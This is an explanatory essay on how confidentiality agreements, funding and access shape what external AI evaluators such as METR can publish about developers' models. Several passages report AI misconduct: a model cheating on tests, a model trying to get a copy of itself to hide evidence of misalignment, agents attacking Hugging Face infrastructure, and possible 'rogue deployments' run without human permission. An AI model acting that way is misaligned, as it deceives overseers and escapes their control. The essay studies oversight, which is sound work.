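# Confidentiality agreements and public dissent by external AI evaluators

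## Who tests AI models from outside, and what counts as public dissent

An external evaluator is an organisation that tests a company's artificial intelligence (AI) models, or reviews the company's evidence about their safety, without belonging to the company. Developers of the most capable models include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside groups have tested early versions of the company's models since GPT-4 launched in March 2023. The testers look for skills that could do great harm, such as planning laboratory work on pathogens or breaking into computer networks, and for signs that a model would deceive the people supervising it.

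Most of what external evaluators examine is secret, so they and the developer sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the evaluator to reveal information the developer has marked or defined as confidential. In exchange, the evaluator gets access to things the public does not, which can include unreleased models, records of a model's reasoning, internal data, and interviews with staff. The contract that lets an evaluator see the evidence for a safety claim can also limit what the evaluator may tell anyone about it.

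Outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether AI developers' safety claims are accurate, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which compares AI unfavourably with consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains. Anthropic acknowledges in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are to see that material and give the public their reasoned conclusions, which only works if they can also publish conclusions the company dislikes.

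### The evaluators, their money and their access

METR (short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. Nearly all its funding comes from donations by foundations, individuals, and pooled charitable funds. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and that it turns down donations made by their employees or at their direction, but it uses a large amount of free model time from these companies. METR does not seem short of money, since its *Updates* record commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

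METR's access has widened a good deal. In early 2026, four developers let it test their most capable internal models for a pilot assessment and read the models' raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access like an employee's. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish.

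Two other non-profits have narrower specialities. Apollo Research looks for scheming, where a model pursues an aim it hides from its users, and SecureBio tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI has given several outside groups direct access to chains of thought to look for scheming, and it has let biosafety testers use models with the safeguards removed. It also offers every assessor money or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline, but OpenAI does not name them, so a reader of an Apollo or SecureBio result cannot tell from OpenAI's account who paid for the work. Philanthropy has covered some of SecureBio's costs. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* reproduces a 2023 funding record in which the investor Jaan Tallinn gives SecureBio $548,000, though the entry is unclear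 about whether SecureBio or METR got the money.

Governments run evaluators too. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) mentions that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is government-funded. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is an office within the Department of Commerce. Government funding does not guarantee more time with a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI and Apollo each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Government and non-government evaluators can also be financially linked, as UK AISI is one of METR's funders.

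Some firms evaluate models for a fee. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as an "embedded" evaluator, one that works inside the developer with access comparable to an employee's. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) describes evaluators who observe models during training, follow the decisions about them and question the staff. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. There is no standard yet for what an embedded evaluator may see or must report. By September 2026, broader doubts about evaluators' independence and the quality of the science of testing had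 reached general news coverage, including *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026).

Evaluators' access to a model varies in depth and duration, which directly affects their ability to dissent. Charnock and colleagues classify access by depth. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model requests and read its responses. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access gives full access to the system, including the ability to retrain it. The time evaluators get before release ranges from none to more than twenty working days. An evaluator with four days of black-box access may well find a dangerous skill but can hardly establish that one is absent, and so is poorly placed to contradict a developer in either direction.

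### The path of one finding

An adverse finding is any result that counts against the developer's safety conclusion, whether or not anyone publishes it. For example, a biosecurity group might test an unreleased model and find that it can talk a novice through a difficult laboratory step, when the developer claims in its draft safety argument that it cannot.

The finding depended on choices the developer made before the test began. The developer picks the version of the model, the number of days and the background papers. By default, OpenAI provides models intended for the public or ready for production. When it judges that an evaluation requires more, it gives deeper access, for example to a "helpful-only" model that answers any request, however harmful. If the group had received only the version with safeguards, the model would probably have refused, and the group would not have discovered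 the skill.

The next stage is testing, where lack of time causes most of the problems. A short window leaves no room to rerun an experiment, repair a faulty one or design a better one after a surprise. Our group might have seen the model succeed with three novices and have no time for a fourth. It will then describe the result as preliminary, and the developer can fairly point that out in reply.

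The group sends its report privately to the developer before anyone else sees it. The developer may then spot a mistake, provide data that answers the concern, or fix the model. When METR and others reviewed OpenAI's testing methods for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI changed its procedure in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. But a fix can also leave the group with a finding about a model that no longer exists. The developer may also be free to withdraw. In its early 2026 pilot, METR let each company drop out before publication without the public knowing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but outsiders can't tell from it whether a fifth company started and dropped out.

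Depending on the contract, a developer may have the right to approve an evaluator's text, which lets it block publication, or only the right to redact specified information. OpenAI reviews and approves its assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Accuracy is the more troublesome ground, because the fact in dispute can be the finding itself, such as whether a novice could follow a laboratory step. The companies in METR's pilot had no right to approve the public report and could only redact or anonymise their own non-public information. METR sent them a courtesy draft a week before publication. It also published a redaction statement, in which it told readers whether any cuts had removed information important to its conclusions.

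If the finding survives, the group may publish its own report, or the developer may summarise the result in the system card, the document it publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. Often both happen. The developer chooses the wording and length of the system card, so a finding that took twenty pages to qualify can become one sentence among dozens of other results.

Some evaluators also review risk reports, in which a developer makes a written argument about the risks of its models and publishes all or part of it. These reviews rely mostly on documents and conversations. For its first such review, METR (2025) used Anthropic's internal documents, Anthropic's written answers and interviews with key employees. For a later one, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw five passages that were missing from the public version and received answers to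 more than two dozen questions.

A review of this kind can come out after the developer has revised the report under review. On 12 March, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's 11 February report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. By then there was a 3 March version, so METR issued a second review alongside the first, with an appendix on the differences between them. This was careful, because publishing only the second review would have left no record of any objections that the revision had resolved.

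### Four ways to disagree

Public dissent, in the strict sense, is a published statement that a developer's conclusion is wrong or that its evidence does not support the conclusion. Adverse findings alone do not qualify. For example, in early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An Anthropic staff member had initiated the exercise. The findings would contradict Anthropic only if it had claimed that the systems had no such vulnerabilities.

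The bluntest dissent an evaluator can publish is that a company's conclusion is wrong. A recent example comes close. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in November most of the METR staff who had assessed the company judged that its models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The two estimates conflict less than they appear to, because they cover different months and not quite the same quantity.

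An evaluator can instead object that "the evidence does not support" a conclusion, without taking a position on whether the conclusion is true. METR did this with the August claim as well. In the private version of its report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the real figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both sides accept the numbers but disagree about what a reader may infer from them.

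Developers describe this second kind of criticism as part of an outside assessor's job. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, says one purpose of outside assessment is to detect safety claims that go beyond the data. It also describes assessors who only lend a developer extra expertise or staff. These assessors may do excellent work, but nobody has asked them whether the developer's conclusion holds, so their presence in a system card is weak evidence that it does.

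When a developer cites an external test as support, an evaluator's statement that it could not tell whether the danger was present takes that support away, even though it does not accuse the developer of error. METR, for example, has written that it lacked the access a proper evaluation would have needed in its early engagements with developers. This kind of statement is easy to lose in a summary, because "the evaluator could not rule out the danger" and "the evaluator found no evidence of the danger" can describe the same work, but only the first would worry a reader.

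Lastly, an evaluator can withdraw or refuse to take part. For example, the biosecurity group might ask for a second week, not get it, and decline to put its name to any result. If it announces this and gives the reason, readers learn that a qualified tester thought the conditions inadequate. They learn nothing from a silent withdrawal, because they probably never knew the group was involved. Engagements can be secret even within an evaluator's own organization. METR (2026) shares the name of the developer whose unreleased model it is testing only with the researchers directly involved, who discuss the model by codename.

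### Why outsiders cannot check the disagreement

In most sciences, a third party checks a disputed result by repeating the experiment. A third party can't do this with an unreleased model because it has no access to the model. By contrast, METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of open DeepSeek and Qwen models done with no company involvement. The weights of these Chinese models are downloadable, so anyone who doubts METR's figures can check them by running the same model.

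Public release of a model gives outsiders only limited help in checking an earlier evaluation. The public version may differ from the one the evaluator tested, and it comes with safeguards that can hide what the model can do. Limits on how many requests a user may send can make a statistically sound test impossible. Even the same version will not give identical answers each time, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that replication may also require the exact prompts and scoring rules, which are often hard to obtain. A failure to reproduce the laboratory result therefore shows very little, whether the person attempting it is a critic or a defender of the developer.

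Some disputes depend on unpublished information rather than the model's behaviour. For example, a reader would need data from Anthropic's private report to check METR's figure of 1.97. Other disputes concern models that a developer uses only internally and may never release. The people who could settle these disputes are the developer's employees and perhaps a second evaluator, who has also signed an NDA. The developer can answer criticism by citing evidence that the critic is not free to discuss.

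## What confidentiality agreements let an evaluator publish

An evaluator that wants to publish a finding that contradicts a developer must comply with the agreement it signed to see the evidence. Few of these agreements are public, but in November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, and METR has described the terms of several of its engagements with OpenAI and Anthropic. These sources are enough to check, clause by clause, whether the biosecurity group could publish its finding that an unreleased model can guide a novice through a difficult laboratory step.

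### What counts as confidential

What the group can publish depends mostly on how the contract defines confidential information. OpenAI's definition covers anything a tester learns about the company's business, products, technology or research while doing the work, as well as the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement. The clause on research publications adds the outputs of any "non-public model" and anything the tester created or discovered by using one. The finding about the novice is therefore OpenAI's confidential information from the moment the group makes it, even though it came from the group's own experiment.

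A model counts as non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it to the general public by the date the tester proposes to publish, so some results stop being confidential when the model is released. But the definition applies separately to each version and snapshot. If the group tested an early snapshot or a helpful-only version, OpenAI may never release that version, in which case the results stay confidential. Those results are also the most likely to count against the developer, because the public version's safeguards would probably hide the skill.

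The excerpts seem to come from more than one type of contract, since some refer to a "Supplier" and another to a "Researcher". The researcher's version is more generous, exempting publications based on models that anyone can use, information that becomes public without improper conduct by the researcher, and anything that colleagues without access to the confidential material work out independently. An evaluator that strictly limits which teams see confidential material might use the last exemption by having a second team repeat the test on the released model.

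Confidentiality under the researcher's version also ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol in about one year, so an evaluator who has to wait two years to publish a finding will usually be writing about a model the company has already replaced.

### Approval, redaction and notice

OpenAI's publication clause requires the tester to submit its text and obtain written approval before it publishes or discloses anything, and the excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's answer. Without approval, the tester's finding stays private, and the public can't tell whether OpenAI refused, OpenAI hasn't answered yet, or the test never took place. A notice period would limit this harm by giving the developer a fixed number of days to respond to a draft, after which the tester could publish.

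Review delays matter because evaluations near a launch run on a tight schedule. METR got access to an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, on 4 November 2025. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. Even a week of review is a large share of such a schedule, and a review with no deadline can delay an objection until after the launch it concerns.

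A redaction right is narrower than an approval right. The developer could remove the name of the laboratory step and the prompts that elicited the answer, but the group could still publish that the model did something the developer had ruled out. Most of the finding would remain if the developer could redact only a short list of categories, such as training methods and hazardous biology. But if it could redact any non-public information, it could also remove the number of novices who succeeded, and readers would see the accusation without the evidence for it.

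Some contracts let the evaluator say whether the developer removed text and whether the conclusions depended on it, as METR did in its four-company pilot. If the biosecurity group had to publish without its numbers, readers would at least learn from such a statement that the developer had removed them. But these statements can't always be very informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), some cuts were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

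### OpenAI's terms, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

The 2023 pilots on GPT-4 and Claude had the most restrictive terms on record. METR's predecessor, a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), did the work under NDA. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a 2024 statement, explains that the team had neither a right nor a responsibility to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies. There was also no formal expectation that the results would inform the decision to release.

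OpenAI chose to be candid about the limits of ARC's GPT-4 test, and the public learned of them from the system card. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks) and never had the version OpenAI launched. The system card said that ARC would need both before anyone could reliably judge the risks.

By 2025 METR could publish its own reports on OpenAI's models. It explained the terms in nearly the same note in its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and, in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR worked under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check for confidential material and intellectual property and leave conclusions about risk alone. METR says it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone because of the review. But it also tells readers that OpenAI had the legal right to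 block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that they should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR published unflattering findings under the informal understanding, but it is unclear how much protection the understanding gave. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating on tests of any public model it had run in its usual setup. It was also able to report internal incidents that OpenAI had told it about, some of which included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Still, METR's overall judgement was one OpenAI would have wanted, that the model did not reach the company's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. METR's conclusions on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were reassuring too. Nobody outside knows what OpenAI would have done with a draft that used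 secret evidence to conclude that a model had crossed the threshold.

The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report is an example of this problem. METR estimated the model's "time horizon" at about 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled human that long. METR then projected how far OpenAI's models might get by April 2026, assuming that the company's internal models could be about 60 days ahead of its public ones. The projection's upper bound was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR adopted a more cautious ceiling of 20 hours, which it still considered too low for catastrophe. OpenAI later gave METR confidential information bearing on these assumptions, and METR says it believes the ceiling is justified. The published table of OpenAI's assurances records only that the company shared such information.

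So readers have to rely on METR's statement that the non-public evidence was reassuring. If it had been worrying, OpenAI could have blocked METR from publishing a warning that depended on it.

What OpenAI's review removed from the GPT-5 report is also public, thanks to a METR employee's reply to an online question. Sato listed three cuts:

- further details and exact wording of the "assurance checklist", the questions METR asks a developer about how it trained and uses the model;
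- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning;
- some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August.

Sato says none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, which is plausible because it is all supporting detail. Of the material that was cut, a sceptic might most want to see the checklist. The later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report summarises OpenAI's assurance that there was no *direct* training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. A reader would want the full wording to judge how much that assurance depends on the word "direct".

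A developer with weaker formal powers over a report may have just as much influence on it. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) says that OpenAI could remove non-public information, and that the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after the company's comments. The investigators also said that, apart from exclusions they identified, they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions. Comments can improve a report, but a statement about deleted information doesn't show readers how a paragraph read before the developer commented on it.

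### Anthropic's terms before and after October 2026

Anthropic's older terms were at least as strict on paper as OpenAI's. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication of their review and redact any part of it. Anthropic used neither power. After its feedback, the reviewers made minor changes to improve the wording, clarity and some of the methodology, but kept all their conclusions.

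In its first review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) could also judge the company's redactions, because Anthropic showed it both the full draft and the draft with passages blacked out for the public. METR found the redactions justified on balance. Publishing that judgment reveals no secrets, but it gives readers a second opinion on whether the developer is hiding something that matters.

The terms of METR's employee-like access in October 2026 removed the veto, as Boero reported. Anthropic kept a right to redact, but accounts differ on how broad it was. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says Anthropic could require the redaction of "certain sensitive findings", which sounds like a limited set. METR's November assessment says Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's account is more direct, and it would let Anthropic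 remove nearly everything METR saw, although METR said that it was able to share its highest-level conclusions freely.

METR had set out its approach to such work on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced the new access. Under that approach, as applied in November, METR had the right to disclose whether the developer had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information. The developer still chooses what to redact, but this disclosure lets readers discount a report that has lost its evidence. METR soon needed this right, because Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

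### The negotiations Reuters uncovered

Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly promised evaluators more freedom than they were offering in private, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over publications because they were concerned about trade secrets. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

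The companies were especially worried about embedded evaluators taking secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company employees to observe the evaluators at work, which could make employees hesitate to tell an evaluator something awkward. Another would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at a second at the same time, which would make it harder for one team to compare developers, as METR did in its pilot.

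Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models work. Anthropic's description fits METR's new terms better than its old ones. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year, yet the review that Jurkovic and colleagues published a week after the Reuters story was still subject to a veto.

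OpenAI answered that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. These statements are hard to reconcile with its contract excerpts, which require written approval before any publication, or with METR's note on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may have been describing how it uses its powers, but an evaluator about to publish something unwelcome would care more about what the contract allows OpenAI to do.

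| Engagement | Could the developer block publication? | What could it remove? | What did readers learn about the terms or cuts? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude pilots, 2023 | Yes; ARC had no right to disclose findings | Everything | For GPT-4, OpenAI's system card gave the limits on access | *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, 2025–2026 | Yes, for risk conclusions resting on non-public information | Confidential information | METR described the terms and said its conclusions had not changed | METR |
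| Four-company pilot, early 2026 | No | Each company's non-public information | METR published a redaction statement | METR |
| Review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Yes | Any part | METR disclosed the veto and reported no redactions | Jurkovic and colleagues |
| Anthropic's employee-like access for METR, from October 2026 | No | Any non-public information | METR could say whether cuts occurred and whether findings depended on them | METR |
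| Anthropic's work with new firms | Yes, at first | Not reported | Anthropic acknowledged the approval right to Reuters | Stan |

### METR's own secrecy rules

Evaluators also set their own limits on what they disclose. METR sorts information about developers' models, its relationships with developers, and its funding into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see an unreleased model's outputs. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

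The important rule for dissent is that METR staff should not comment on developers based on non-public information. They must be able to support their comments from public information alone, and must say that they are relying only on it. For example, an employee may point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but should avoid announcing that a company has nothing close to a certain capability, unless it is in an official METR communication. An employee who is alarmed by something non-public they learned at a developer's offices therefore can't write a personal post about it, and has to persuade METR to publish the concern.

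Staff must even be careful about confirming that METR lacks access to a model, since a few denials would let a listener work out which models it can access. This caution is sensible, but it makes it awkward for an employee to correct someone who assumes that METR has tested a model and found nothing wrong. Siloing information within METR also leaves few colleagues who can check a worrying interpretation or back it up.

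### Which clauses the case for confidentiality justifies

Developers have good reasons for wanting confidentiality, the most obvious being to prevent misuse. If the biosecurity group published its full transcript, it would give readers instructions for the laboratory step. Publishing a working method of getting past a model's safeguards would also enable misuse, at least until the developer fixed the flaw.

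Trade secrets matter for more than profit. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive. If an evaluator revealed a technique that made AI research faster, every rival could use it, which should concern people who fear that AI is advancing too quickly. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for its November redactions, which it said targeted information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

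Confidentiality also helps evaluators get access, because a developer that expected them to publish everything would show them only what it was willing to make public. OpenAI's disclosure of its internal incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of what an NDA can enable, and METR counted the disclosure in the company's favour. METR also calls it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental leaks of sensitive intellectual property.

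Fears about leaks are reasonable, because a small non-profit that holds secrets from several rival companies is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that spring. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

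Finally, evaluators make mistakes. A new firm might misread an experiment and raise a false alarm, and the developer may be the only party that knows enough to spot the error.

These arguments strongly support NDAs and letting developers review drafts and remove specified details. Their support for approval rights is much weaker. An evaluator can say that a developer's evidence does not support its conclusion without revealing a recipe or training method. An approval right also won't stop a hacker, or an employee who takes secrets to a rival. Security controls and access limits address those risks better. The danger of disclosing an unfixed flaw justifies delaying publication, and a notice period with a limited extension can provide that delay.

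Some conclusions reveal secrets even without supporting details. For example, announcing that a company's unreleased model can do most of the company's research would tell rivals a great deal. But an evaluator can usually state such a conclusion less precisely, and METR's November assessment is evidence that conclusions can remain intact after very heavy redaction.

The best argument for requiring a developer's approval before publication is that evaluators can make mistakes. Anthropic at least limits this requirement to new firms, though its answer to Reuters, as Stan relays it, gives no date when a firm stops being new. But approval would make the developer the judge of errors in criticism of itself. Letting the developer comment on the draft and publish a reply would deal with honest mistakes and still let the evaluator disagree. Keeping an agreement's terms secret, or forbidding an evaluator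 to say that the developer removed text, is even harder to justify.

Even justified redactions can remove information that readers need. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains that losing this information matters so much in this field because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could simply check. If there were a mature method, readers could accept a verdict alone because they would know how the evaluator had reached it. Without one, readers given only a verdict would have to trust the evaluator's judgement, and other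 researchers could neither find its mistakes nor build on its work.

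## How dependence on access and money discourages dissent

An evaluator can have every contractual right to publish an adverse finding and still decide against it. Suppose the biosecurity group's agreement gives the developer no right to approve publication and lets the developer redact only the details of the laboratory step. The group could publish its finding, but it would also like to test the developer's next model, and the developer doesn't have to invite it back. The group may hold back for that reason even if the developer never threatens to exclude it.

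In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo described a similar problem in financial auditing. An auditor who already knows a client's books can do next year's audit more cheaply than a newcomer, and switching auditors costs the client money too. The current auditor can therefore charge more than the work costs, and it loses those future profits if the client dismisses it. The bigger the profits, the weaker the auditor's incentive to report something the client would rather hide. The prospect of losing access can weaken an AI evaluator's incentive in the same way, even if the evaluator takes no fee.

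### What it costs to publish one finding

A simple version of DeAngelo's argument shows how large this incentive can get. Let A be the value to the evaluator of one year's access. Let δ be the discount factor, which says how much next year's access counts today. With δ = 0.9, next year's access counts for 90% of this year's, the year after that for 81%, and so on. If the access would otherwise continue indefinitely, all the future years together are worth

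δA + δ²A + δ³A + … = A·δ/(1 − δ)

Now let π be the chance that the developer ends the access because the evaluator published. The expected cost of publishing is π times that sum. If V is the value the evaluator places on publishing the finding, it publishes only when

V > π·A·δ/(1 − δ)

With δ = 0.9, future access is worth 9A, because 0.9 divided by 0.1 is 9. If π is 0.2, the threshold is 1.8A, so an evaluator facing a 20% risk of losing access would suppress any finding they value at less than 1.8 years of access. The 20% is invented, but even a small risk can matter a lot when future access is worth nine times A.

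An evaluator can lower the threshold by working with more developers. Suppose it gets the same total access from four companies in equal parts, and only the company it criticises might retaliate. It then risks only a quarter of its access, so the threshold drops to 0.2 × 9 × A/4, or 0.45A. This protection disappears if the other three companies retaliate whenever the first one does. It also disappears if the evaluator criticises all four at once and each has a 20% chance of retaliating, which brings the expected loss back to 1.8A.

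The model leaves out the evaluator's reputation. An evaluator has good reason to publish a serious finding, because it could lose its donors, its staff and the public's trust if caught burying it. DeAngelo argued similarly in a second 1981 paper that an auditor with many clients has more to lose from being caught and so is more trustworthy. But reputation only deters evaluators who expect that someone might find out. When a company collapses, people go back and ask what its auditor knew. A buried finding about an unreleased AI model might never come out, since outsiders can't run the model and everyone who saw the result has signed an NDA.

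It also treats π as fixed, even though a developer that drops a well-known critic would have to explain why, and the embarrassment might easily harm it more than the original finding did. The prospect of embarrassment restrains developers most when the public knows about the engagement and expects it to continue, and hardly at all when the engagement is highly secret. A developer can also retaliate less visibly, by shortening the testing window or answering questions more slowly, which outsiders would struggle to distinguish from delays caused by a heavy workload.

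The biosecurity group could also publish its finding in milder language, or tell the developer privately and hope for a fix. If the private warning works, publication adds less, so V is smaller and silence is easier to justify. The group may even have an unselfish reason to stay quiet, because it expects next year's model to be more dangerous and wants to be there to test it. This reason is probably the hardest to guard against, because an evaluator can reason this way every year without feeling that it has compromised.

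### How METR published the Frontier Risk Report

Direct evidence about how evaluators make these choices is scarce, because evaluators rarely disclose that they held back. One exception is METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, whose summary describes how METR's relationships with the companies affected both the process and the report's text.

The assessment covered whole companies from 16 February to 16 March 2026, rather than a particular model before its launch. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their models, along with non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how quickly it was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, but had no right to approve the public report that METR wrote next.

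A company could leave silently any time before it approved the release of any of its information. Since the private reports came first, a company could apparently have read METR's private assessment of it and then withdrawn. In terms of the model, the silent exit removes the embarrassment that would normally discourage a developer from dropping its evaluator. METR says it offered this option partly because it needed strong working relationships. The option may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part in something with no precedent.

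The same concern for relationships affected how METR handled redactions. METR set what it calls a "relatively high bar" for contesting a company's cuts. It told readers about a cut only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective call. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's key claims, and METR did not flag them individually. Text without a redaction note may therefore still be missing details that METR considered less relevant to its conclusions.

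METR shared the draft with the companies for a week to give them notice, not to seek their approval, but it did make minor edits for accuracy and add some information in response to their comments.

METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. Many good editors would cut such claims anyway, but METR lists these omissions among the effects of its reliance on the companies' goodwill, which suggests that it might have kept some of them if it had been writing about companies it didn't depend on. The admission also covers only unflattering claims. If METR kept flattering claims that were equally weak, the report would favor the companies slightly, even if every sentence in it were true.

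The omissions fit the model quite well. A shaky claim about a side issue has a low V, so even a small risk to the relationship is enough reason to leave it out. The omissions are much weaker evidence of what METR would do with a solid finding that a company was badly wrong.

METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, and it attached no conditions to this. The lack of comparisons may be the bigger loss, because a regulator or a worried employee would want to know which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring. But the company that looks worst in a comparison has the most reason to refuse to take part next time.

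METR says it stands by its claims and conclusions despite all this. Its main finding was that the companies' internal AI agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. Dependence on access didn't stop METR from publishing this alarming conclusion about four companies as a group. METR might have found it harder to publish the same conclusion about one named company, which would have faced the embarrassment alone.

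### When the developer pays

A paid evaluator also has a fee to lose. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluation. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic said it does so because the pooled or government funding it would prefer does not exist yet. Several developers would pay into a pooled fund and someone else would choose the evaluators, so no single company could punish a critic by ending its contract.

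Anthropic deserves some credit for acknowledging the conflict of interest in its arrangement with Accenture, but the conflict remains. Accenture's evaluators are supposed to attack Anthropic's newest models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. These are the tasks most likely to produce findings that Anthropic would dislike.

Anthropic and Accenture also agreed, under a December 2025 partnership, to invest jointly in a "Claude Center of Excellence" inside Accenture to design AI products for business customers. Accenture is now a paid evaluator of Claude, a very large user of it, and a seller of services built on it. A public warning that Claude was unsafe could cost Accenture sales even if Anthropic took the criticism well, and the model doesn't include those lost sales.

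If Accenture made $50 million a year in profit from all its dealings with Anthropic, then with the same δ and π as before, a finding would have to be worth more than $90 million to Accenture before publishing it made financial sense. The real profit could be far higher or lower. The threshold also depends heavily on whether Anthropic can end the arrangement early. If the two companies have agreed on five years of funding that Anthropic can't withdraw, π is close to zero for the fee until renewal, although the other business would still be at risk.

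DeAngelo's argument about large auditors is somewhat reassuring, because Accenture has many other clients and could survive losing Anthropic more easily than a small testing firm could. But most of those clients hire Accenture for consulting and computer systems, and it isn't obvious that they would leave if it buried a finding about AI safety. Still, payment doesn't rule out dissent, since financial auditors sometimes report bad news about the clients who pay them.

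METR has dealt with this problem by refusing money from AI developers, so a developer that takes offence at a METR report can't stop METR from paying its staff. Its funders include the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks.

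The free model time makes METR less independent, because METR uses it for research and engineering as well as evaluations and would otherwise have to pay for it. This is probably the easiest part of its dependence to replace, since METR has plenty of money and anyone can buy time on a public model, whereas donors can't buy it access to an unreleased model or a company's internal data.

Access may also help METR raise money. METR's donation page lists the *Frontier Risk Report*, which it describes as based on models and information from the four companies, as one of three examples of what donors have made possible. If the companies cut METR off, it would have no second edition to show its donors. The other two examples are studies of how long a task AI agents can complete and how AI affects the productivity of experienced programmers. METR could do much of that kind of research without any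 company's cooperation, so it would still have research to publish if it lost access.

### When Anthropic withheld models from the UK institute
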